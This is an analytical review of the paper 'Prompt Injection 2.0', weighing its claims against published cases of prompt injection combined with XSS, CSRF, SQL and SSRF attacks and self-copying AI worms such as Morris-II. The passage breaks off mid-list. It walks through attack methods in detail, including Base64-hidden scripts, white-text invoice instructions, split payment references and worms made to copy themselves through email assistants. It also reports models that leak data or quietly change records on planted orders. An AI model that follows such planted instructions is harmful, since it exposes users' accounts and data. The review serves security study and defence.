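# "Prompt Injection 2.0": prompt injection combined with web exploits and self-copying prompts

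## What does the paper claim, and what evidence does it offer?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In July 2025 Jeremy McHugh, Kristina Šekrst and Jon Cefalu of the AI security company Preamble published *Prompt Injection 2.0: Hybrid AI Threats*. They argue that attackers now combine prompt injection with older ways of attacking websites, and with prompts that spread from one AI system to the next. In their view, neither website defences nor AI defences are enough alone, because website defences miss the part of such an attack that happens in language, and AI defences miss the part that happens in the browser or the database.

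The weakness comes from the way developers build these products. A developer who wants a translation service writes an instruction ("translate the following into French"), and the program pastes the customer's text after it, so the model receives both as a single string. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model has no separate categories for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. If a customer types a command instead of text to translate, the model may therefore carry it out.

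That is direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and needs no access to the system. David C's example is a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools, for example to send email, query a database or browse. Security specialists have long used the name "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. David C thinks language models are inherently confusable, and that developers should plan for the damage because they cannot rule it out.

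Three older web attacks recur throughout the paper:

- Cross-site scripting (XSS) gets a website to run an attacker's script in another user's browser.
- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.
- SQL injection gets a database to run commands that an attacker has slipped into an application's input.

A hybrid attack joins prompt injection to a conventional software flaw of this sort.

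The similarity between prompt injection and SQL injection misled some careful people at first, because the standard defence against SQL injection is hard to adapt to language models. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. A reader soon pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such slots, and that injections placed in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current model designs.

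### Preamble and the question of who was first

Preamble has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells guardrails, which are filters and rules that control what goes into and comes out of a language model. In October 2024 Preamble (2024) announced a US patent on ways of mitigating prompt injection, with exclusive rights to use or license them. Cefalu and McHugh, who is the chief executive, founded the company and are two of the three inventors on the patent. The paper's list of recommended defences begins with Preamble's own, though the company's commercial interest doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

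The abstract also opens by claiming that Preamble discovered prompt injection in May 2022 and reported it responsibly to OpenAI. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble emailed OpenAI on 3 May, OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. This stayed private until late September, when Cefalu declared himself the discoverer in a comment under a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2022). He wrote that he was going public because the issue was in the news and people had begun to use the attack in the wild.

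By then others had described the attack in public. On 13 May 2022, ten days after Preamble's email, a Twitter user posting as @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, were vulnerable to something like SQL injection. The tweet used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" and outlined how one might extract a service's hidden instructions. On 5 September eight researchers, seven of them at Preamble, posted a paper describing "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3. On 11 September Riley Goodside published examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation task and printed a taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, proposed the name "prompt injection" the following day. Many accounts credit him with the name, but Willison (2025) credits @himbodhisattva.

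Preamble's claim holds up fairly well against this record. The emails appear only on the company's own site, but their dates can be checked against its patent filings. *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* (Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman, 2026), the company's second patent on the subject, cites provisional applications of 4 and 12 May 2022, both titled "Mitigation for Command Injection in GPT". So Preamble had identified the problem, under another name, before the earliest known public mention of it. "First discovered" is still slightly too strong, because the documents establish only the earliest dated report. Since that report was private, @himbodhisattva presumably reached the same idea independently within a fortnight, which suggests the problem was probably easy to find.

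Branch, Cefalu and colleagues published *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* in September 2022, and the 2025 paper builds on it as foundational research. They wrote 40 prompts that told a model to disregard its instructions and give a named item a wrong label. For GPT-3 they present a single screenshot, in which the model rated the planted label more likely than the correct one by a margin of nearly 14%. They report success rates only for three smaller models. The rate was 0.425 on BERT and 0.675 on both RoBERTa and ALBERT, which with 40 prompts would mean 17 successes on BERT and 27 on each of the others.

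Those three models are an odd choice for the purpose because they predict a missing word from the words around it and were not trained to follow instructions. A planted word nearby can change the prediction without anything resembling a hijacked instruction. The screenshot is therefore closer than the statistics to what people now call prompt injection. Branch and colleagues also found that standard automatic measures of text similarity mostly failed to detect the corrupted answers, which is a useful warning to anyone who relies on such measures as a safety check.

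### The taxonomy

McHugh and colleagues sort prompt injection threats under three headings, with seven types in all.

| Heading | Type | What it covers | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vector | Direct | Instructions in the user's own prompt | A user orders the model to drop its earlier instructions |
| Delivery vector | Indirect | Instructions in outside material that the model processes | A compromised web page or malicious PDF |
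| Attack modality | Multimodal | Instructions in images, audio or other non-text input | Hidden text in an image |
| Attack modality | Code injection | Getting the model to write or run malicious code | A plain-language request that yields Python for taking over a machine |
| Attack modality | Hybrid | Prompt injection combined with a traditional web exploit | An injected prompt that delivers an XSS script |
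| Propagation | Recursive | Prompts that modify themselves over time | A prompt that makes the model alter its own standing instructions |
| Propagation | Autonomous | AI worms: injected prompts that make an agent pass the same prompt on to other agents | An email that infects an email agent, which forwards it |

In an invented example of the attack, a supplier sends a company a PDF invoice with a line of white text on a white background. An employee uploads it to the company's chatbot and asks for a summary. The model follows an instruction in the hidden line and includes a short script in its answer. The chatbot's web page shows the answer without output encoding, the step that converts text so that a browser displays it instead of running it as code. The employee's browser runs the script, which can then act within the employee's logged-in session.

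The delivery vector is indirect because the instruction came in a file. The modality is hybrid because the injected prompt leads to cross-site scripting, but "code injection" fits equally well because the model also wrote malicious code. "Multimodal" would fit too if the invoice were a scan with the instruction hidden in the image. The case has no propagation category because the script runs once, in one browser, and copies nothing.

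Most attacks, like the invoice, leave that heading blank. It can still be useful if it identifies rare but dangerous attacks, as AI worms plausibly are. The "recursive" label is harder to defend, because a prompt that rewrites a model's standing instructions persists in one place and does not spread. The modality heading also has gaps. Goodside's translation trick and the CV with the invisible line both used plain text, produced no code and exploited no web flaw, so neither has a modality under this scheme, even though both are very typical prompt injections.

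The overlap between "code injection" and "hybrid" is the more serious fault because it affects how the paper classifies its own examples. McHugh and colleagues put a flaw in the Python library Vanna.AI, publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-5565, under code injection, while they put prompts that make a model write unauthorised SQL under hybrid. But the published attack on Vanna uses SQL before reaching Python, so it could fit either category.

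Vanna turns a question in ordinary English into a database query, runs it and, by default, draws a chart of the result. JFrog, the security company that reported the flaw, traces the text through the program in *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024). Vanna first prompts the model to write the SQL. It then sends a second prompt, containing the user's question and the finished SQL, to get Python code for the chart. Vanna runs whatever Python comes back.

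JFrog's first attempt simply ordered the model to forget its instructions. The model complied, but its reply was not valid SQL, so the database rejected it. The researchers then asked for a valid query that just returned a sentence, and wrote that sentence as an order to the model. The database accepted the query, the sentence was included in the second prompt, and the model put the researchers' line of Python at the top of the chart code. That line only listed the files in a folder, but any other Python would have run just as readily.

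NVD's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes the Vanna flaw as CWE-94, a general category for programs that let outsiders influence the code they run. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, lists a severity score of 8.1, or "high". A hybrid attack combines prompt injection with a conventional software flaw, so Vanna should be in both categories. The application makes the same mistake in Vanna as in the SQL cases, treating text from a model as trustworthy code, although a Python interpreter executes that text in Vanna and a database engine does in the SQL cases.

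JFrog offers a simpler but more useful division. An "isolated" prompt injection hits a model whose output is only displayed on screen, while an "integrated" one hits a model whose output feeds into commands or decisions. Developers can use this division to find the point where output turns into action. JFrog recommends, among other things, running code at that point in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can do little harm. Vanna's maintainer responded to the report with a guide to hardening the software. The paper's seven types work better as a checklist of things that can go wrong than as a classification, because two analysts could easily assign the same incident to different types.

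### What the evidence consists of

*Prompt Injection 2.0* is a literature survey. McHugh and colleagues ran no experiments. They collected published attacks and proposed defences, arranged them under the taxonomy, and argued for layering several defences.

According to the abstract, the analysis incorporates recent benchmarks showing how three standard web defences fail against "AI-enhanced attacks": web application firewalls (WAFs), which block web traffic matching known attack patterns; XSS filters, which look specifically for scripts; and CSRF tokens, secret values that a site puts in its own pages so that it can recognise forged requests. Such a benchmark would need a set of attacks, a set of configured defences and a count of how many attacks got through, ideally alongside the count for ordinary attacks on the same defences. The body of the paper contains no such figures. It asserts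 that firewalls struggle, gives reasons why they might, and acknowledges that studies of success rates in the wild are limited. The only work in its reference list with "benchmarking" in the title concerns indirect prompt injection against language models, not the performance of web defences.

These reasons are fair, but they concern only the point where the attacker's text enters the application. A firewall that looks for suspicious strings will find little to flag in an ordinary English sentence, and the database will treat a query written by the application's own model as legitimate. The reasons don't show whether defences further along, where the script reaches the browser or the query reaches the database, would stop the attack. The abstract's sweeping language covers those defences too.

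The remaining evidence is a set of demonstrations by other people, including an account takeover through DeepSeek's chatbot, a ChatGPT plugin that leaked private data, and attacks on applications that write SQL on request. Each shows that an attack worked on a specific product at the time. None gives a failure rate for firewalls, filters or tokens, and readers have to consult the original reports to learn which defence was missing in each case.

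## How does prompt injection become a web attack, and do ordinary web defences stop it?

In most of the original reports, the application lacked a defence that web developers have used for years. The model passes the attacker's text to a browser or a database, sometimes removing its disguise first, and the damage depends on what the application does with the model's output. The main exception is request forgery through an agent, where the usual web defence doesn't apply.

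### Scripts in the browser

The paper's main XSS example is an attack on DeepSeek's chatbot by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who described it in *DeepSeek AI*, a 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red. He first asked the chatbot for a bulleted list of the strings that testers use to look for XSS. When the chatbot wrote the list, his browser ran one of the strings as code. So the site was inserting the model's answers into the page as HTML without output encoding.

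Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for those characters. For example, "<" normally opens an HTML tag, but after encoding, the browser just displays it.

Rehberger had so far attacked only himself. To reach another user he needed a way to get his text in front of that user's chatbot, and DeepSeek let people upload documents. He also found that a single token, stored in the browser where any script on the page could read it, was enough to take over a session. The attack then works like this:

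1. The attacker writes a text file containing a script in Base64, a reversible code that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The file tells the model to decode the string and print only the result, without code formatting.
2. The victim uploads the file to the chatbot.
3. The model decodes the string and prints the script as its answer.
4. The site inserts the answer into the page unencoded, and the victim's browser runs the script inside the logged-in session.
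5. The script reads the token.

Rehberger's demonstration only displayed the token in a pop-up, though he says code to send it elsewhere would be easy to add. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after he exchanged a few messages with the company.

Rehberger used Base64 because recognisable scripts tend to trigger WAFs and make models refuse. The encoded script is unlikely to match a WAF's patterns, and the model decodes it only after the WAF has checked it. McHugh and colleagues are right about this weakness, although Rehberger does not report that DeepSeek had a WAF.

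"Prompt Injection 2.0" gives a wrong explanation of why CSP fails. It claims, without citing a source, that CSP filters "whitelist AI-generated content as trusted". A CSP is a set of rules that a site sends to the browser along with the page. One rule might allow scripts only from the site's own address. A strict policy also blocks any script written directly into the page unless it carries a one-time code from the site. The browser can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text, so a CSP cannot single out AI output for trust.

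Rehberger does not mention CSP. Since his script ran, DeepSeek's page must have had either no policy or one loose enough to allow scripts written into the page. Perhaps McHugh and colleagues had loose policies in mind, but those let through anyone's script, not just a model's.

A bank made the same mistake with its chatbot in 2026. *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company Positive Security tried out the new assistant at the company's own business bank. The researcher asked it to add a payee whose name was an HTML image tag, and the page treated the tag as HTML. A filter blocked the best-known way of attaching a script to an image, but a rarer way from a public list got through. The researcher had a script running within two minutes of first using the chatbot.

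The bank had no CSP. The script could load more code from any server, send requests to the bank as the customer, and pass the responses to an outsider. In the demonstration it fetched only the customer's email address, but multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

Positive Security then looked for places where an outsider could leave text for a customer's chatbot to read. One was a PDF invoice with white text on a white background. When the customer uploads it and asks the chatbot to add the payee, the model repeats the payee's "name", including the script in it. A direct command to the AI agent was more likely to trigger the bank's safeguards, so the researchers instead wrote in the invoice that the name was strange and asked to verify it.

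The other place was the reference line of a bank transfer. References in SEPA, the euro payment system, hold at most 140 characters and cannot contain angle brackets, so an attacker could hardly ever use them to get a script into an ordinary banking page. Positive Security sent two one-cent payments. Each reference held half of the script, with plain abbreviations in place of the forbidden characters, and the references also included an instruction to join and decode the halves. When a customer asks the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the model receives both halves and can assemble them. The demonstration fell a little short of this because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own prompt. They were wary of sending many such payments through a live bank.

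The character limits didn't help because they applied before the model decoded the text, but encoding the output did. The bank reported a fix two days after it received the report, and in a quick retest the chatbot's answers seemed to be encoded every time. Some answers had been encoded even before the fix, more often when the script was complicated, which suggests the model was sometimes encoding them itself. A developer needs to do the encoding in the application's own code so that it applies to every answer.

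Quarkslab, another security company, found a similar flaw during an authorised attack on a client's live system and recreated it in a mock medical assistant. The chatbot's page ran a script in the model's answer, and the site lacked a proper CSP. Other users could also open a stored conversation by its address because the server never checked who owned it. An administrator who followed a link to the conversation would give the attacker control of the whole platform. Quarkslab mainly recommended validating and encoding every response from the model, with a strict CSP as an extra defence.

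That order of priority seems right. A strict CSP should have stopped the scripts at DeepSeek and the bank, because both were written directly into the page. But a CSP works best as a second barrier, and it can be bypassed, as researchers showed in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

### Requests made with the user's authority

McHugh and colleagues classify another of Rehberger's attacks as CSRF, which is misleading. In 2023, ChatGPT users could add plugins that connected the model to outside services. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, the victim has one plugin that reads web pages and another, from the automation company Zapier, that has permission to read the victim's email.

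The victim uses ChatGPT to visit a page where the attacker has left instructions. ChatGPT follows them, fetches the victim's latest email through Zapier and summarises it in 20 words. It then adds the summary to the end of a URL on the attacker's server and opens that URL with the browsing plugin. This sends the summary to the attacker, because the server receives the full URL in the request.

This is a confused deputy problem. The attacker has no access to the email account, but ChatGPT does, and the attacker's text directs how ChatGPT uses that access. Browser CSRF is also a confused deputy problem, but it works differently. When a malicious page triggers a request to the victim's bank, for example, the browser automatically attaches the victim's login cookie, so the bank's server accepts the request as the victim's own.

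CSRF tokens stop that, because the malicious page cannot read the bank's own forms and so cannot supply the secret value in them.

A CSRF token would not have stopped the Zapier attack. The request came from ChatGPT, which the user had authorised to make such requests and which would have needed any required token for legitimate requests too. The failure came earlier, when ChatGPT treated a stranger's text as the user's instructions. CSRF tokens address a different problem, so it is odd to count this attack as a failure of those tokens.

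Rehberger called the attack "Cross Plugin Request Forgery". In a follow-up, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, he pointed out that it also exposes private data. A CSRF attacker normally cannot see the site's reply, so CSRF is mostly useful for changing things, such as a password. ChatGPT, however, reads the reply and can pass it on. The attack can make changes too. In his demonstration with the Chat with Code plugin, instructions from outside made a user's private GitHub repositories public. OpenAI removed that plugin because it did not ask the user for confirmation, which OpenAI's policy required.

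Zapier added a confirmation step that the user must complete while authenticated, which ChatGPT can't do on the user's behalf. A "click here to confirm" link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have included an instruction for ChatGPT to click it. If users read what they approve, the authenticated step stops the attack before any email leaves the account, although it doesn't prevent the injection itself.

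Tokens do help when an attacker uses real CSRF against an AI product. In October 2025 the browser security company LayerX reported that a malicious page could write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, the store of details that ChatGPT carries from one chat to the next. When a user who is logged in to ChatGPT follows a link to the page, the page makes the browser send a forged request that adds the entry. In a later chat, ChatGPT reads the entry and may act on it. In LayerX's example, a programmer asks for code and gets a script that downloads more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT attached a warning to that script, but it was easy to miss.

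According to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), the entry would remain until users found it in their settings and deleted it. LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which check was missing.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a hypothetical version in which the false memory is the attacker's payment address. The user might ask for payment details weeks later and get the attacker's address from the assistant. The entry need not contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for commands could miss it. A CSRF token on the request that writes to memory, or a check on which site the request came from, would block the attack before the false memory is saved.

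It would not block every route into memory. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to hide prompts that tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The assistant reads the prompt and makes the memory entry itself, so the request to write it is genuine, as it was with Zapier.

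A web flaw can also deliver the prompt. Koi Security found such a flaw, ShadowPrompt, in Anthropic's Claude Chrome extension, which had over three million users. The extension accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, made by Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and it had an XSS flaw because it accepted messages from any website and displayed their text as raw HTML.

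An attacker's page could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and send it a script. The script passed a prompt to the extension, and Claude received the prompt as though the user had typed it. The user only had to visit the page. Koi Security writes that an attacker could then read the user's Google Drive or send email in the user's name.

Ordinary web fixes removed the flaw. Anthropic made the extension accept prompts only from the exact address claude.ai in January 2026, and Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA in February. The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in March. A defence that screens web pages for suspicious instructions would probably have missed this attack, because the prompt arrived through the channel reserved for the user.

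### Database queries

The evidence for SQL injection is more systematic. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and published them in 2025 as *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They built a job-listings website with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. The model turned a question into SQL, LangChain ran the SQL on the database, and the model wrote an answer from the results. LangChain offered a "chain", which ran one query per question, and an "agent", which could run several.

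Pedro and colleagues gave the chatbot's database connection full permissions on every table, a setup they call naive, so that the model would be the only safeguard. They ran seven attacks 30 times each, then repeated them on a bookshop application with four defences.

| Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
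| Change a record | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Read out a whole table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Falsify answers through text planted in the database | 100% | 60% | Second model as guard |
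| Change a victim's email address through planted text | Not possible | 100% | Restricted permissions; second model as guard |

The first three attacks needed no trick because the chatbot wrote whatever SQL the user requested. Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt, one of which told the model to refuse any request except to read data. Simply telling the model to ignore the rules failed, but it complied when the attacker included a made-up record of the same request succeeding. Another rule limited each user to their own data, and the attacker got around it by claiming to be another user.

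The indirect attacks used the job description field, which any employer could fill in. One planted description contained an instruction for the model to report that there were no jobs. Another made the agent replace a victim's email address with the attacker's and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. Changing the address could let the attacker take over the account.

Six other models were also vulnerable wherever they could run the chatbot reliably, except that the email attack did not work on GPT-4, which was the hardest to fool overall. Simple versions of these prompts mostly fail on newer models, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found when they tried similar techniques in 2026.

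The four defences work in quite different ways:

- **Restricted permissions** give the chatbot its own database account, which can read but not write. The database enforces this whatever SQL the model produces. The limits apply to whole tables, so the chatbot may still read rows that belong to other users.
- **Query rewriting** covers that gap. A program wraps each query so that it runs only on the rows the current user may see, at an average cost of under two milliseconds.
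- **Preloaded data** means putting the user's own records in the prompt beforehand, so that the model has no need to query for them. This becomes expensive with large records.
- **A second model as guard** reads the query results and looks for planted instructions. It added about 0.4 seconds per question, and an attacker may be able to fool it in the same way as the first model.

Together, the defences stopped all seven attacks. Pedro and colleagues did not try new attacks designed to beat them, and this omission matters most for the guard. The result for the permissions should hold up better because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

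McHugh and colleagues correctly write that such attacks bypass parameterised queries, because the model writes the command itself. They cite a study by Pedro and colleagues for the attacks, but their own recommendations omit database permissions and query rewriting, the conventional measures that provided most of the protection in that study.

### Does the model create the flaw?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who cite *Prompt Injection 2.0* on XSS, argue that the model usually gives the attacker a way to reach an existing flaw, such as a page that displays text unencoded, rather than creating a new one. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) differs in emphasis, describing language models as amplifying and transforming old web threats.

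The bank case supports both views. The missing encoding was an old kind of mistake, but without the model an attacker could hardly have exploited it through a payment reference. The ChatGPT plugin attack fits the first view less well, because Zapier's service worked as designed. The danger came from letting a model that reads strangers' web pages call that service.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested another kind of attack, server-side request forgery, in which the attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker cannot reach. They built a concert-ticket site whose assistant had one tool, which fetched web addresses. An administrative service ran on the same machine and accepted requests only from that machine. They deliberately left out URL safeguards, so the tool would fetch any address the model gave it.

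In April 2026 they tried four direct attacks on each of seven models, ten times each, and supplied the target address every time. The attacks were probing for running services, reading user records, deleting data, and triggering a change that returned no visible reply. Out of 40 attempts per model, Llama 3.3 carried out all 40, DeepSeek R1 37, Qwen3 Coder 36, Gemini 3 Pro 17 and GPT-oss 13. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. Gemini and GPT-oss both refused some of the attacks on every attempt but carried out the deletion all ten times.

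The researchers then put a list of permitted addresses in the assistant's instructions, which stopped every direct attack. They also planted a concert review containing a fake notice that the list now included the administrative service. Five models never acted on the notice. GPT-oss had followed the planted text in five of ten attempts without the list and followed it in none with the list, while Llama's count rose from six to ten. Each set of ten attempts ran in a single conversation, so one reply could influence the next, and small differences may mean little.

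The two perfect scores are encouraging, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not tune their prompts to particular models, as a determined attacker would. They recommend having the application itself build each address from a checked event number, and using network rules to block internal addresses. Either measure should work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, though they tested neither.

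## Can an injected prompt copy itself from one agent to another?

An injected prompt can copy itself from one agent to another in laboratory tests. Researchers have written prompts that make each agent pass them to the next, and in many trials such a prompt survived 20 transfers in a row. Nobody seems to have documented one spreading among real users.

An AI worm needs an agent that reads outside text, such as incoming email. The text has to make the model repeat the attacker's instructions in its output, and another agent has to read that output. The attacks on DeepSeek's chatbot and the bank's assistant stopped at one victim because the output went to a browser, not to another agent.

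Email is an obvious channel. Suppose Alice and Ben each have an assistant that answers email and searches old messages for background:

1. The attacker sends Alice an email containing a self-copying prompt, and her assistant stores it with the rest of her mail.
2. Ben writes to Alice. Her assistant searches the stored mail for related messages, and the attacker's email is among the results.
3. The model reads the attacker's email as background and follows the instructions in it. It writes Ben a reply that includes private details from Alice's other emails and a copy of the prompt.
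4. Ben's assistant stores the reply. When a later search picks it out, the same thing can happen to whoever Ben is writing to.

Developers call the search in step 2 retrieval-augmented generation. The software compares the new message with the stored ones and adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. An infected email can therefore sit in a mailbox for a long time, doing nothing until a search retrieves it.

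### Morris-II

This is roughly how Morris-II works. It is named after the Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread across the internet. McHugh and colleagues describe Morris-II as fully autonomous and say it spreads "through email agents and document chains without user interaction". Their description only partly matches the original research, which exists in several versions.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) attacked an email assistant they had written themselves, to avoid releasing a worm into the wild. In the first version of the study, the assistant replied to email automatically, using either GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Pro. Its mailbox held 49 real emails from one of the researchers and one infected email.

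The worm's success depended on how many stored emails the assistant gave the model. When Gemini Pro received 5 to 15 stored emails, it copied the prompt every time the infected email was included, but the search included that email for only 5–10% of incoming messages. With 20 to 30, the search included it 20–60% of the time, and the model copied the prompt and leaked data in 40–80% of those cases. With more than 30, the search usually included the infected email, but the model mostly failed to copy the prompt. At best, the worm would reach a new assistant once every two to five emails.

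In a second attack, the researchers altered the picture in an emailed advertisement so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The change made the open model LLaVA classify the email as something to forward instead of as spam. This worm spreads as soon as the email arrives, without waiting for a search, but making the image required access to the model's internal workings.

The revised version of the study is larger and less automatic. Cohen and colleagues built mailboxes for 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the model received 20 stored emails, about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts it wrote contained both leaked information and an exact copy of the prompt. This could be an underestimate, because inexact copies might also have worked. But the infected email began with a paragraph from Wikipedia's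 article on Enron, which made it resemble the other mail. In a separate test, the email was retrieved 77.1% of the time with that opening and 19.5% of the time with a generic greeting. An attacker who knows where the victim works could use the same trick.

The researchers also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees. They made sure the infected email was always in the model's prompt, so this test measured copying and not retrieval. The success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th transfer and fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the prompt and leaked data almost every time at the 20th transfer, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped to 64%.

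In the revised version, a user asks for each draft and then sends it. The user can see the leaked details in the draft, and can also see the prompt unless the attacker disguises it with invisible characters. "Without user interaction" therefore describes only the automatic assistant in the first version. Both versions tested email, so the "document chains" are harder to find. Cohen and colleagues argue that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace have the features the worm needs, but they did not test it on either product.

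The worm is also of limited use for stealing private details, because the prompt can change what the assistant writes but not who receives it. The details go to the user's next correspondent, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use the worm to embarrass people or to distribute spam and propaganda.

In the version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* published at the ACM CCS security conference, Cohen (2025) reports that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. The speed depends on how much email people send. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, infecting 20 clients would take about 100 emails, each to a different person with a vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in 100 had such an assistant, a client sending 50 emails a day would infect a new one about every ten days.

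To stop the worm, Cohen and colleagues propose a detector called the Virtual Donkey, which measures how much wording the model's output shares with each email in its prompt. It caught every infected output in the test set and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of the harmless ones. The project page for *Here Comes the AI Worm* gives a false-alarm rate of 1.7% for a later version, which adds at most 38.3 milliseconds per email.

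The detector did nearly as well on worms with other goals and other wording. It did worse on a different collection of emails, Hillary Clinton's, where it scored between 0.79 and 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works. If an attacker had each model rephrase the worm's instructions, the copies would share less wording with the original and might get past the detector.

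### Prompt Infection

Morris-II spreads between different people's assistants. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied spread within a single application, where several agents divide up a task. One agent reads an email, PDF or web page, and others, such as a strategist, a summariser and a writer, work on the result in turn. They planted prompts in the material the first agent read and ran the agents on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

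To steal data, the prompt gives different agents different jobs. The agent that first reads the prompt passes it to an agent with database access, which adds confidential records and passes the prompt and records to an agent that writes code. That agent writes a program that sends the records to the attacker. For scams and malicious links, the last agent gives the user the attacker's message without the prompt, so the user sees nothing odd.

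Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying prompts with a simpler attack, in which the planted text only has the first agent repeat an order to the second. When all agents could see the whole conversation, self-copying raised the success rate of scams, malicious links and false content by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. For data theft, self-copying helped with three agents, but with more agents the simpler attack did better by about 8% on average, because copying the prompt at every step gave the agents another chance to make a mistake.

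When each agent saw only part of the conversation, the self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often, since any agent that failed to pass it on stopped the attack. But the simpler attack rarely got past two agents, so only the self-copying prompt worked on longer chains.

Overall, the attacks worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. GPT-4o ignored the planted prompt more often, but it made fewer mistakes when it followed the prompt.

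McHugh and colleagues write that these infections spread "following epidemiological patterns". They base this on a separate simulation by Lee and Tiwari, in which a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Lee and Tiwari infected one agent by overwriting its instructions. The prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. The number of infected agents rose quickly at first and then levelled off, which Lee and Tiwari call logistic growth.

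So the phrase has some support, but the design of the town explains much of the pattern. Each agent talks to one partner per turn, so the number of infected agents can at most double each turn. Growth then slows as infected agents increasingly meet each other. Almost any prompt that copied itself reliably would produce a similar curve.

The spread also depended on inflating the prompt's importance score, a step that McHugh and colleagues leave out. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the infected prompt an average score of 1.94. Lee and Tiwari added a line telling the model to score the prompt 10, and it did so every time. Without that line, the infection died out after three turns.

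Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which two kinds of agent infect each other. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they produce a growth factor of 1.092 per round, just above the threshold of 1. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store lowers the factor to 0.381. The growth factor for real systems can't be determined from a simulated town in which every agent is vulnerable and constantly talking.

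Lee and Tiwari also tested a defence called LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent knows the message did not come from the user. McHugh and colleagues present tagging as a way to stop agents from executing untrusted instructions, but alone it reduced the attacks' success by only 5%. Combined with marking, which inserts a special symbol into agents' messages, it stopped every attack. Combined instead with an instruction never to alter the user's request, it left a 3% success rate. Marking alone had also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari devised a way around the symbol, after which 76% succeeded. They wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get past tagging.

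### What counts as spreading

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (January 2026) that prompt injection has become a form of malware, which they call promptware. They divide attacks into seven stages, one of which is "lateral movement", or spread to further agents, users, applications or systems. Among 36 prominent studies and incidents, they found lateral movement in none of the three from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026. These counts may overstate how common it is for prompts to copy themselves between agents, because lateral movement also includes other kinds of spread.

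This definition covers much more than self-copying. An attack qualifies if a compromised assistant opens another application on the same device. The eleven cases fall into these groups:

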